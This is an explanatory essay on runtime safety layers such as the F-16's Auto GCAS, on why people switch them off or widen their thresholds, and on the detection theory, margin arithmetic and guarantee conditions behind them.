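# Why operators and commanders switch off runtime safety layers: false trips, conservative margins and wartime pressure

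## Runtime safety layers and the ways people stop using them

A runtime safety layer is software that continuously checks whether a vehicle or machine is heading into danger and, if so, corrects or replaces the commands of the person or program controlling it. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) surveys its applications, including road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft, manipulator arms and aircraft. The approach is attractive because engineers can verify a simple safety action much more easily than they can verify a human pilot or a neural network, and they need not repeat the work each time the pilot or network changes.

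That guarantee holds only if the layer is on and its settings are the ones the engineers verified. People can switch the layer off or change its settings. One explanation for why they would is that safety layers interrupt too often or limit performance, and that war makes people less patient with either.

### The recovery over Arizona in May 2016

A student pilot from an allied air force was practising a fighter manoeuvre in an F-16 over the Arizona desert when he passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. It was in full afterburner, according to the caption to the declassified video in Air Combat Command's *Point of recovery*. An automatic voice called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, followed the dive in a second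 F-16 and radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The system had reached the F-16 fleet in autumn 2014.

Hobbs and colleagues put the jet's lowest point at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives a figure below 4,400 feet, presumably measured from sea level. The sources also differ on the date. Thuloweit's account for the Air Force, *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, gives 5 May, while *Automation saves another pilot*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, gives 6 May. The student told Thuloweit that he woke to hear his instructor calling, saw the ground coming up and pulled on the stick, but by then Auto GCAS had started the recovery. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student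 or Auto GCAS had saved the jet. He and his colleagues worked it out afterwards from the head-up display recording.

The student was the *primary controller*, meaning the pilot, software or learned system that a safety layer supervises. The *monitor* in Auto GCAS predicted the jet's path and compared it with a terrain profile drawn from onboard elevation data. A *threshold* is the value at which a monitor acts, which in Thuloweit's account was reached when the predicted path touched the terrain profile. Engineers add a *margin* to a threshold to cover sensor error, delay and imperfect models; in Auto GCAS, the margin consists of buffers around the terrain. The roll to upright and the 5-G pull were the *fallback*, the simple, verified action that takes over when the monitor trips.

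The next stage is the *return of control*. Auto GCAS is a "latched" design because it holds its manoeuvre until the jet is on a path clear of the ground before returning control to the pilot. Other latched layers keep control until a human operator has assessed the problem or supervised a reset. An unlatched layer returns control as soon as the condition that tripped it has cleared.

The monitor has to predict danger because the fallback may not be able to prevent it if it acts too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the system out of danger. If the brakes can slow the car by at most one unit of speed per unit of time, a car moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so at distance d from the wall it is in the safe set only if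 v is at most √(2d). The monitor's threshold has to be at the edge of the safe set or inside it, and most of the problems come from choosing how far inside to put it.

With the system off, none of this would have helped the student. His squadron's pre-takeoff checklist includes confirming that it is on.

### Switches, filters and warnings

Auto GCAS passes the pilot's commands through unchanged until the monitor trips, and then the fallback replaces them entirely. Engineers call this switching design the Simplex architecture. Its weakness is that the changes are abrupt. Near the boundary where the monitor trips, the layer can switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers.

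The alternative is a filter, which adjusts commands without discarding them. At each moment it selects the safe command u closest to the primary controller's desired command, u_des, by minimising ‖u_des − u‖² subject to the constraints that keep the system inside the safe set. If the desired command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Filters intervene more smoothly than switches but need more computing power. They probably also irritate people differently. A pilot notices each fly-up (an automatic pull away from the ground) and can count it, but may experience a filter that trims every command slightly only as a sluggish aircraft.

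One aircraft can have both kinds of safety layer. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A filter would correct the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the aircraft inside a set area. The test aircraft also has its own safety trips, which turn off the whole experimental controller, including the filter, and restore the aircraft's ordinary flying qualities. A human safety pilot can take over at any time. With a network as primary controller, nobody at the controls feels the interruptions as an F-16 pilot does. The motive to remove the layer lies instead with people who want the network's full performance, and they may be nowhere near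 the aircraft.

A warning has a monitor and a threshold but, unlike a safety layer, no fallback, so it protects only if somebody responds. In May 2016, the pilot was unconscious and could not respond to the cockpit voice or the radio calls. Experiments on false alarms often use warnings, but they are still informative about safety layers because both can be wrong in the same ways. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to start out assuming that a machine is perfect, so its errors quickly wear down their trust.

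But automatic recoveries differ from warnings in ways that matter here. A false warning takes a moment's attention and the operator can ignore it, whereas a false activation moves the aircraft and the pilot has to cancel it or wait for it to end. That gives the pilot a stronger reason to want to be rid of the system. However, Auto GCAS still protects a pilot who distrusts it until he switches it off, while a warning stops protecting a pilot once he no longer believes it. A warning also has to leave the person time to react, so its monitor must look further ahead than an automatic recovery needs to, which gives it more chance of being wrong. An experiment in which false warnings slow people's responses therefore supports the idea that errors destroy trust, but it doesn't show how often people would turn off an automatic layer.

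### False trips, nuisance activations, missed detections and conservatism

A *false trip* is an activation when no danger was present, and a *missed detection* is a real danger on which the monitor does not act. Which matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. Failing to detect a person between the doors is unacceptable, but reopening them unnecessarily is tolerable because people can take the stairs. In a fighter, an unnecessary interruption is a serious problem, and the designers of Auto GCAS accepted only a very low rate of false trips. They even ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements.

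*Nuisance activation* is a wider term. It covers any activation that the operator judges unneeded or too early, including correct ones. For example, a fully alert pilot dives steeply at a target, intending to pull out in one second. His predicted path touches the buffered terrain profile, so the fly-up begins and he loses his aim. If he had fainted in that second, the same fly-up would have saved his life, and the two dives look identical from the trajectory alone.

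"Rhett" Butler, an F-16 test pilot and weapons officer, told the military aviation site Fighter Sweep that he had found the system very reliable, with few unnecessary fly-ups. He said those few came in formation flying or in steep dives and air-to-air manoeuvring, and that he could easily cancel them with a paddle switch. Butler did not separate false trips from correct activations that came sooner than he liked, and a pilot in the cockpit has little reason to. The distinction matters to engineers because better terrain data might cure a false trip but will not help with a correct activation that comes too early.

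*Conservatism* is the degree to which a layer forbids states or actions that are in fact safe. It often arises because engineers generally cannot compute the largest possible safe set for a complicated machine, so they use one that they can prove safe, which may be much smaller. Conservatism is a property of the design and a nuisance activation is an event during operation, and either can occur without the other. A layer may be very conservative about states that no pilot ever visits, in which case nobody complains. A filter may also be conservative in states that matter without producing a distinct event, because its only effect is that the aircraft turns less tightly than it could.

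### How protection is lost

| What happens | Who decides | What it does to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | The operator, often without any conscious decision | The operator skips the check that the layer is on, disregards its warnings or cancels its activations out of habit |
| Inhibiting | The operator, with a control that the designers provided | The layer, or one of its functions, stops for a time, a place or a mode |
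| Widening the threshold | The operator, by choosing a less protective setting | The layer stays on but lets the system come closer to danger before it acts |
| Reconfiguring | The organisation: a squadron, a company, a manufacturer, a test team | Everyone who uses the machine gets different settings, or a layer that no longer intervenes |
| Waiving | An authority: a regulator, a certifying body, a senior commander | Operation goes ahead with formal permission to do without the layer, or without the tests that would have verified it |

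An F-16 pilot has the first three options. He can interrupt a recovery, turn Auto GCAS off, or choose between "norm" and "min" modes. "Norm" has buffers that suit most flying, while "min" shrinks them so that he can fly low without nuisance activations, but with less protection. "Min" is a widened threshold that the designers foresaw, so choosing it is hardly misuse, though a pilot who leaves it on for the whole flight gives up some protection when he doesn't need to. Hobbs and colleagues also report that the off switch helped pilots to trust the system, so removing it to keep the protection on could make pilots less willing to accept the system.

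Organisations can change a layer without any operator touching a control. In Have Raider, an earlier test of autonomous formation flying that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe, the aircraft carried Auto ACAS, a sister system that prevents mid-air collisions. The test team used it only to record when it would have acted, and relied on the human safety pilot to avoid collisions. A team may make this choice without distrusting the system, because it wants data before it lets new software move the aircraft.

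The decision to grant a waiver is made even further from the cockpit. The official who signs it may never have experienced a false trip, and may be weighing a deadline or a campaign against a risk that other people will run. A waiver leaves paperwork, but a pilot's decision to switch a system off may leave much less of a record. The requirements for Auto GCAS, for example, call for data on every activation, but there are no activations to record when the system is off.

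All five reduce *coverage*, the share of dangerous events that occur while the layer is on and correctly set. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That is good evidence that the fallback works, but coverage can't be calculated from it, because a count of saves leaves out every dive that ended in a crash with the layer off.

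It also leaves out the jets that never had the layer. According to Airman Magazine, Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme then stopped because of a study of accident data. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data in 2003 and found them unusable because the study had not set the accidents against hours flown. In 2001 an F-16 without the system flew into the ground, killing Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer. Cases like this fall outside the question of why people switch a layer off, but the more than twenty years without protection show that operators switching a layer off is not always the main cause of lost coverage.

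### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim that false trips and conservative margins lead people to give up their protection is really a chain:

conservative design → nuisance activations → lost trust or lost performance → switching off → lost protection

Each step in the chain can fail to lead to the next. In a psychological study during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably cause pilots to turn the system off. The remark summarizes the chain, and Hobbs and colleagues repeat it as a warning to designers, but it is one pilot's prediction about his colleagues. Butler, by contrast, had experienced unnecessary fly-ups, cancelled them and continued to praise the system. Perhaps annoyance leads pilots to switch the system off only when nuisance activations are frequent, or when cancelling a single one is hard.

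A commander may also want a layer off even though he trusts it completely, because it blocks safe manoeuvres he needs. This is the most plausible way for war to lead commanders to switch layers off, since it makes performance more valuable without making the layer less accurate.

*Mission need* is a similar-looking but rival explanation. If a commander wants the aircraft in states that really are dangerous, and accepts the danger, then even a perfect layer with no conservatism would get in his way. Better engineering resolves complaints about forbidden safe manoeuvres, but it doesn't help a commander who has chosen the risk. People will describe both cases as "operational necessity", so telling them apart requires checking whether the forbidden states were in fact safe.

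Operators may also switch a layer off out of *habit*, without any nuisance activation. They may do so because they always have, because the last crew left it off, or because they disliked the idea before trying it. In remarks reproduced by AOPA, Mark Skoog, the NASA project manager for Auto GCAS, said that pilots resisted the system at first but completely reversed their opinion within weeks of its arrival in the fleet. Skoog had argued for the technology for years and is not a neutral witness. Still, if he is right, most of those pilots distrusted the system before they could have experienced a false trip from it in service, and flying with it changed their minds. Distrust that precedes use and then fades looks more like habit or reputation than like the chain, in which distrust grows with exposure to a layer that trips too often.

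With *poor training*, the operator may misread a mode, forget the checklist item or not realise that a setting lasts beyond the task he chose it for. A record that shows only that the layer was off cannot identify which of these happened, or whether annoyance played a part. The order of events would help. Switching off should follow nuisance activations if they are the cause, and be more common among crews who have had more of them, whereas if training is the cause, it should be concentrated among newcomers and fall after instruction.

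The remaining rival explanation is an *equipment fault*, in which nobody decides to switch the safety layer off. On 6 May 2023 an F-16C took off into cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea and lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds later. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* records that at that moment the aircraft reported a failure of its ground collision avoidance system, which also disabled a related function that lets a pilot start a recovery himself. The pilot's main attitude display kept showing a false horizon without any failure flag. He became disoriented and ejected two minutes and forty-one seconds after takeoff, with minor injuries. The board's president attributed the crash to both the power loss and the weather. Investigators could establish the sequence because the flight control computer and a crash-survivable memory unit had preserved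 the data.

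## Theory of false trips: rare dangers, noisy sensors and worst-case margins

Conservative design leads to lost protection by first causing nuisance activations, some of which result more from base rates than from bad engineering. A monitor detects danger from imperfect measurements, so when real danger is rare, even a very accurate monitor can be wrong most of the times it acts.

### Two distributions and one threshold

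Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of such judgements, and much of the early work on it came from radar research. Suppose a monitor combines everything it measures, such as height, speed, dive angle and the terrain ahead, into a single danger score. When no collision is coming, the score is usually low, but noise makes it vary, so the scores from many safe moments form a bell curve. The scores from moments before a collision form another bell curve, centred on a higher value. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width), is called d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better the score separates danger from safety.

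If the curves did not overlap, an engineer could put the threshold between them and the monitor would never make an error. When they overlap, any threshold misclassifies some moments. Safe moments that score above it are false trips (Type I errors), and dangerous moments that score below it are missed detections (Type II errors). Raising the threshold reduces false trips but increases missed detections.

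Only a larger d′ reduces both errors at once, and that takes better sensors, maps or models. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, point out that users can do little to improve a system's ability to discriminate, but can easily move its threshold. Similarly, a squadron at war can't get better terrain data by the next morning, but it can change a setting.

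The overlap also depends on how far ahead the monitor has to predict, so warnings are more prone to error than automatic recoveries. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, attributes the unnecessary alerts from early collision warnings in cars to sensor error or to a situation that changed after the alert, such as the car ahead turning off the road. Hobbs and colleagues add that longer predicted recovery paths may be more sensitive to noise. The designers of Auto GCAS counted a fly-up as nuisance-free only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

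### Rare dangers and the share of justified activations

In a hypothetical example, a fleet flies 100,000 sorties (single flights), and on 10 of them the aircraft gets into real danger. The safety layer detects 98% of real dangers and has a false trip on 0.1% of the safe sorties. On average, it activates correctly 9.8 times and falsely about 100 times, so only about 9% of its activations are justified.

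The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the base rate (the share of sorties with real danger), s the detection rate and q the false-trip rate, then:

share of justified activations = s·p / [s·p + q·(1 − p)]

The odds that an activation is justified are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by s/q. In the example, s/q is 980, so an activation is strong evidence of danger. But the prior odds are only about 1 to 10,000, so the odds that an activation is justified are about 1 to 10.

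A pilot can learn very little from a single accuracy figure about how many activations are false. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they knew it was 98% reliable. The layer in the example also detects 98% of dangers, but ten out of eleven of its activations are false.

The same calculation applies outside aviation. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) applies it to a search for alien radio signals, in which 10 artificial signals are hidden among a million and the algorithm misclassifies 0.1% of signals of either kind. Only about 1% of its detections would be real. In computer security, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, because attacks make up so little of the traffic. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba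 (1997) concluded in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn drivers of collisions that were not going to happen.

Rare events can still be detected reliably. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) contrasts mass surveillance, where the base rate dominates, with DNA matching, where the ratio s/q can be around 10¹². With one suspect among a million people, a DNA match still gives odds of about a million to one. A ground-collision monitor probably lies between the two. An aircraft pointing at a hillside two seconds from impact is very strong evidence of danger, at least if the position and the map are right.

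People also misjudge what counts as a "low" false-trip rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear understanding of this two decades after Axelsson's warning. Part of the difficulty is that a rate can be measured per sortie, like the 0.1% in the example, or per check. A monitor that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in a one-hour sortie, so an error rate of 0.1% per check would produce about 36 false indications.

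Suppose the fleet wants half of all activations to be justified. If detection stays at 98%, the layer can have only 9.8 false trips in 99,990 safe sorties, or about one in 10,200, which is a tenth of the earlier rate. If both curves are normal with equal width, d′ would have to rise from about 5.1 to about 5.8, which takes better equipment. The fleet could reach the same share with its existing equipment by raising the threshold, but detection would fall to about 92%. Per 100,000 sorties, it would have about 90 fewer false trips and would miss 0.8 dangers, up from 0.2. Someone has to decide whether the reduction in false trips justifies the additional missed dangers, because the share of justified activations doesn't measure how serious each kind of error is.

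### How margins add up

Many nuisance activations come from the margin that engineers added beforehand to cover noisy readings, rather than from a noisy reading at the moment of the trip.

Suppose that a layer has to keep an aircraft clear of the ground, and that four independent errors can each cost it up to 10 metres of height: one in the terrain map, one in the navigation, one in the altimeter and one from delay in the controls. The cautious engineer adds them and gets a margin of 40 metres. Another engineer argues that four independent errors will rarely all be large and harmful at once. She adds the squares and takes the root:

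√(10² + 10² + 10² + 10²) = √400 = 20 metres

This is the *root sum of squares*. It works because the variances of independent errors add up, whereas their standard deviations do not. If 10 metres is two standard deviations for each error, then 20 metres is two standard deviations for the total, so a 20-metre margin covers the total with the same confidence as a 10-metre margin covers one error. The gap between the methods widens with more errors. With sixteen, the two margins would be 160 metres and 40 metres.

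A pilot who wants to fly level at 30 metres can do so with the smaller margin. With the larger one, the layer would intervene constantly, even though he is nearly always clear of the ground, and he would have good reason to switch it off.

But the smaller margin gives less protection. If the errors follow normal curves, the total will exceed 20 metres in the harmful direction about 2.3% of the time, and 40 metres only about once in 30,000. The smaller margin also assumes that the errors are independent. If the navigation and the altitude reading both rely on the same satellite signal, one fault may push both in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the two-standard-deviation margin rises from 20 metres to about 32, and with perfect correlation it rises to 40.

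An opponent makes this worse because he doesn't have to wait for the errors to line up by chance. He may be able to jam or falsify a navigation signal, and to place his defences so that aircraft have to come in low over poorly mapped ground, in the steep manoeuvres where a delay loses the most height. Each error may still be no larger than 10 metres, but there is no longer a reason to expect the errors to partly cancel. A peacetime record in which the total never exceeded 20 metres is weak evidence here, since nobody was trying to line the errors up. The argument for a smaller margin is therefore weakest in wartime, when commanders most want one.

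Mathematical guarantees usually require the larger figure. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters for systems with an unknown disturbance, w, which can take any value in a set W. Such a filter may pass a command only if the safety condition holds for every w in W, however unlikely. When W is a box, it's enough to check the corners. Four errors that each range from −10 to +10 metres make a box with 16 corners, and at one corner all four errors reach 10 metres in the harmful direction. The filter therefore has to allow for 40 metres, whether the errors come from chance or from an enemy.

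Approximation restricts the aircraft further. To predict where a disturbed aircraft might go, engineers often compute a box that is certain to contain every position it could reach, but also includes some it can't. They approximate the safe set too. One example in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial is a mass on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. Their proof covers an ellipse with about 69% of the area of the permitted square, and they note that it isn't the largest safe set available. Engineers can reclaim some of the excluded area by simulating the recovery forward from each state. A complaint that a layer is too conservative could be about the margin, the box or the ellipse. Better computation can shrink the box or enlarge the ellipse without reducing protection, but cutting the margin does reduce it.

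### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let C_F be the loss from a false trip and C_M the loss from a missed detection, each compared with the correct response in the same situation. Let f_danger(x) and f_safe(x) be the heights of the two bell curves at the monitor's score x.

Tripping is a mistake only if the aircraft is safe, so its expected cost is proportional to (1 − p) · f_safe(x) · C_F. Not tripping is a mistake only if the aircraft is in danger, so its expected cost is proportional to p · f_danger(x) · C_M. Tripping is the cheaper choice when the latter is larger, which rearranges to:

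f_danger(x) / f_safe(x) > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_F/C_M]

The left-hand side is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable this score is in danger than in safety. Botzer and colleagues give the same rule in terms of payoffs. The layer should act only on stronger evidence if dangers are rare or false trips have serious consequences, and on weaker evidence if a missed detection would be catastrophic.

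For the illustrative fleet, the original setting corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 14 at the threshold. (The figure of 980 was an average over all scores above the threshold, most of which are far more alarming than a score that only just reaches it.) That setting is the cheapest one if a miss costs about 700 times as much as a false trip. Other settings of the same layer are cheapest under other assumptions:

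| Dangers detected | False trips per 100,000 sorties | Missed dangers per 100,000 sorties | Share of activations justified | Cheapest setting if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 0.2 | 9% | 700 false trips |
| 95% | 20 | 0.5 | 32% | 70 false trips |
| 92% | 9 | 0.8 | 50% | 25 false trips |
| 75% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 95% | 0.6 false trips |

These figures assume perfect bell curves, which real error distributions seldom match at their far ends. Even so, they show why a low share of justified activations is poor evidence that a layer is badly set. A setting that makes half of activations justified is best only if a crash is no worse than about 25 interrupted sorties, and one that makes 95% justified is best only if an interruption is worse than a crash.

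Suppose that the fleet goes to war and that combat makes an interruption ten times as harmful, because a fly-up during an attack can spoil the attack or lift the aircraft into view of enemy guns. C_F/C_M rises tenfold and so does the required likelihood ratio, which moves the fleet from the top row of the table to the one below it. This adjustment is rational. Botzer and colleagues give the example of a cook who might want a less sensitive smoke alarm while making a stir-fry. The tenfold rise in the likelihood ratio shifts the threshold by only a small amount, less than half a standard deviation on the danger score.

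But combat changes p as well. If the fleet flies low and this raises the odds of real danger fivefold, the prior-odds term falls to a fifth, and the threshold rises only twofold overall. At that setting the layer detects about 97% of dangers and misses about 1.4 of the 50 that now occur in 100,000 sorties. A commander who allows for the harm from interruptions but not for the low flying would raise the threshold tenfold, and the layer would miss about 2.7.

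The net effect can also be a lower threshold. If low flying raised the odds of danger twentyfold, the threshold should fall by half, even if each interruption did ten times as much harm. War may also make a miss worse, if the fleet can't replace its aircraft or a pilot who survives a crash would be captured, and that would lower the threshold further.

So some widening of the threshold in wartime can be rational, but how much depends on ratios that whoever widens it should be able to state. The calculation also covers only average losses. A setting that reduces them may still lie outside the range that engineers verified, and the proof of safety would then not cover it.

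Switching the layer off is justified only under much stronger assumptions. At its original setting, the illustrative layer causes about 100 false trips and catches 9.8 dangers, so it is worth keeping on as long as a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false trip. In peacetime the ratio was 700, and after the tenfold rise it is still 70. With five times as many dangers, the break-even ratio falls to about two. The case for switching off is stronger if the layer does harm even when it doesn't trip, for example if a filter makes the aircraft sluggish throughout a dogfight. Switching off would also be sound if there were good reason to think the monitor had stopped working properly, perhaps because of jamming. Annoyance at the number of false trips isn't enough, since the calculation already includes them.

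### Costs, estimates and reactions outside the rule

The formula uses one figure for the harm from a miss and doesn't specify who suffers it. A commander may count the lost aircraft and pilot but not the village underneath, or the other crews who must fly the next mission one aircraft short. If he counts only half of the total harm, his threshold will be twice as high as it should be. The undercounting is worst when the person who chooses the setting is not on board, as with a waiver.

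The threshold is a product of ratios, so errors in estimating the inputs carry directly into it. Under pressure, these errors would probably push the threshold too high, because a spoiled attack is visible the same day and somebody has to explain it, while nobody sees a small rise in the odds of hitting a hill until a collision happens. This is a plausible guess about commanders rather than a finding, and the experimental evidence on how people set thresholds is mixed.

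In Botzer and colleagues' first experiment, 72 engineering students acted as quality inspectors. A red or green signal indicated whether a product was faulty, and the students set the signal's threshold. The researchers varied the share of faulty products (15% or 85%) and whether missed faults or false alarms cost more. When false alarms became the costlier error, the students should have raised the required likelihood ratio nearly sixfold, but they raised it by a factor of less than 1.7. Psychologists call this pattern of adjusting in the right direction but much too little "sluggish beta".

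This suggests that operators will widen a threshold by less than the rule allows when interruptions become more harmful. But the students were risking a few shekels, and faults were never rarer than 15%, so the result may not carry over to rare and deadly events. Students who could see what share of the alarms would be justified at each setting adjusted well to changes in the fault rate, but they still adjusted too little to costs. Asked how they had decided, students in a second experiment often said they aimed for about 95% certainty about one kind of outcome and about 85% about the other. A pilot who wanted 95% of activations to be justified would have to choose the setting in the bottom row of the table, which misses a quarter of all dangers. Botzer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues in which participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about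 30% of the time.

Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, conclude that users often cannot find the best setting, because they react strongly to false positives and because the information they need is hard to collect. In the illustrative fleet, a pilot who flies 4,000 sorties in a career would expect four false trips and 0.4 justified ones. About 98% of such pilots would have at least one false trip, and about two thirds would never have a justified one. Estimating p would take the records of the whole fleet, because one pilot's experience is too limited.

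The rule also counts only the interruption as the harm of a false trip. If false trips lead people to switch the layer off, as the test pilot quoted earlier predicted, each one does further harm. Suppose that after every false trip the pilot left the layer off for his next 100 sorties. On average, he would fly into 0.01 real dangers without protection, which adds about a hundredth of a miss to the harm of each false trip. The interruption alone was equivalent to only one seven-hundredth of a miss, so the total is nearly eight times the original figure, and the best threshold rises by the same factor. If pilots do react like this, designers should choose the wider threshold in peacetime, before anyone has had a reason to switch the layer off.

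## Theory of the guarantee: what remains after a threshold is widened or a layer is off

The engineers' proof and its conditions determine what an operator gives up by moving a threshold outside the range they verified.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The usual guarantee has four conditions. If the system starts in the safe set, the layer is on, the threshold includes the required margin, and all errors and disturbances stay within the limits that engineers allowed for, then the system stays in the safe set. Let x(t) be the state of the system at time t and S the safe set. Let D be the distance from danger at which the layer acts, and D* the smallest such distance that includes the full margin. Let w(t) be the errors and disturbances at time t, and W the set of values that engineers allowed for. Then:

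if x(t₀) ∈ S and, at every time t ≥ t₀, the layer is on, D ≥ D* and w(t) ∈ W,

then x(t) ∈ S at every time t ≥ t₀.

The primary controller doesn't appear in this statement, so the guarantee is the same for a good pilot, an unconscious one or an untested neural network. This is why engineers can leave the primary controller unverified.

An operator can break any of the conditions, most obviously by switching the layer off or widening the threshold. Switching the layer on too late breaks the condition on the starting state. If the layer comes on when a car is 20 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, it will brake, but the car will still hit the wall. So an operator who inhibits a layer for one task and then restores it gets the guarantee back only once the system is inside the safe set again.

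A commander can break the modelling assumptions while leaving the layer on and its settings unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model. The planned Have Leash test, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft, shows how many assumptions there can be. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues assumed that the aircraft would fly only by day and in good visibility, between a set minimum and maximum altitude, with no other traffic nearby except a photo aircraft. They also assumed a pre-planned manoeuvre by the leader and a safety pilot on board. These limits are sensible for a test, but a commander who sent the same aircraft out at night, at low altitude, behind a leader who was dodging missiles, would break most of them.

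When a condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but an accident doesn't become certain or even likely.

### Braking at 45 metres instead of 55

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and that a safety layer brakes if the driver doesn't. The brakes slow the car by 5 m/s². Up to 0.5 seconds can pass between the trigger and the start of braking, and the sensor can overstate the distance by up to 5 metres. The trigger distance has to cover all three:

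- braking: 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres
- delay: 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres
- sensor error: 5 metres

The verified trigger distance is therefore 55 metres. Somebody finds that the car brakes too early and cuts the distance to 45 metres. In the worst case, the sensor reads 45 metres when the obstacle is only 40 metres away, and the car covers another 10 before the brakes act. The car then has 30 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s.

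If the sensor is exact and the delay is only 0.2 seconds, the car covers 4 metres before braking and 40 while braking, and it stops with a metre to spare.

| Trigger distance | Worst case within the engineers' limits | No sensor error and a 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | Stops just at the obstacle | Stops 11 m short |
| 54 m | Hits at 3 m/s | Stops 10 m short |
| 50 m | Hits at 7 m/s | Stops 6 m short |
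| 45 m | Hits at 10 m/s | Stops 1 m short |
| 40 m | Hits at 12 m/s | Hits at 6 m/s |
| Layer off, driver does not brake | Hits at 20 m/s | Hits at 20 m/s |

Cutting a single metre loses the guarantee that the car never hits the obstacle, but much of the benefit survives. Crash energy is proportional to the square of the speed, and the worst crash at the 45-metre setting has a quarter of the energy of a crash with the layer off. An operator choosing between widening the threshold and switching the layer off should nearly always widen the threshold.

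Sometimes a weaker guarantee also survives. If the obstacle is replaced by a painted line with 10 metres of empty road behind it, a car at the 45-metre setting may cross the line, but it always stops before the end of the empty road. Control theorists call this *input-to-state safety*, and *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) is an early formal treatment. A disturbance can push the system out of the original safe set but not out of a larger one. According to *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), the boundary of that larger set moves further out as the disturbance grows. The guarantee is therefore useful only when there is safe room beyond the original boundary, which an aircraft crossing a ridge lacks if rock lies directly behind that boundary.

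An operator can also make the layer act later and keep the full guarantee by reducing speed or improving the equipment. A car that slows slightly, to 17.6 m/s, can safely use the shorter trigger distance because its braking, delay and sensor terms add up to just under 45 metres. On the equipment side, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that predicts where the vehicle will be when a delayed command takes effect, and tests it on a simulated cruise control. An error in the assumed delay acts as a disturbance, so a more accurate prediction gives a stronger guarantee. The filter adds most of its extra caution near the edge of the safe set and hardly affects the driver deep inside it.

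### Safe returns and the normalisation of deviance

Using a widened threshold rarely reveals that it is unsafe. Suppose the delay is always 0.2 seconds and the sensor error is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to +5 metres. At the 45-metre setting, if the driver fails to brake, the car hits the obstacle whenever the sensor overstates the distance by more than a metre, which is 40% of the time. If the driver fails to brake once in 1,000 approaches, there is one crash in 2,500 approaches, and a driver who makes 200 approaches has a 92% chance of never crashing.

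So a layer that would fail in 40% of real emergencies will look fine to more than 90% of drivers. With the layer switched off, 82% of drivers would still have a clean record.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how organisations draw the wrong conclusion from records like this. People come to accept departures from expected performance because nothing bad has followed from them, which she calls the *normalisation of deviance*. Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after hot gas escaped through rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, they were convinced that they had fixed the problem. They attributed other incidents to unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so common that they took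 it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted, and each safe return strengthened their belief that it was not a threat. Vaughan found the same pattern in the loss of Columbia in 2003, after years in which foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle.

The driver at the 45-metre setting would get much the same signals. One day the car stops a metre short, and the next day it stops four metres short because the sensor happened to understate the distance. The driver might naturally conclude that the first stop was a fluke.

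The comparison is limited because Vaughan studied two disasters, which can't show how often organisations tolerate an anomaly and are right to. The people involved also didn't think they were breaking rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find managers who had ignored the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. NASA also grounded the shuttle for problems that clearly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct. The concept therefore fits a squadron or company that moves a setting a little at a time, with a review at each step, better than it fits a pilot who flips a switch he knows he shouldn't. Vaughan adds that NASA's reviews didn't help much because the reviewers depended on the project teams for their information. A review board that is told only "no crashes at 45 metres" has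 the same problem.

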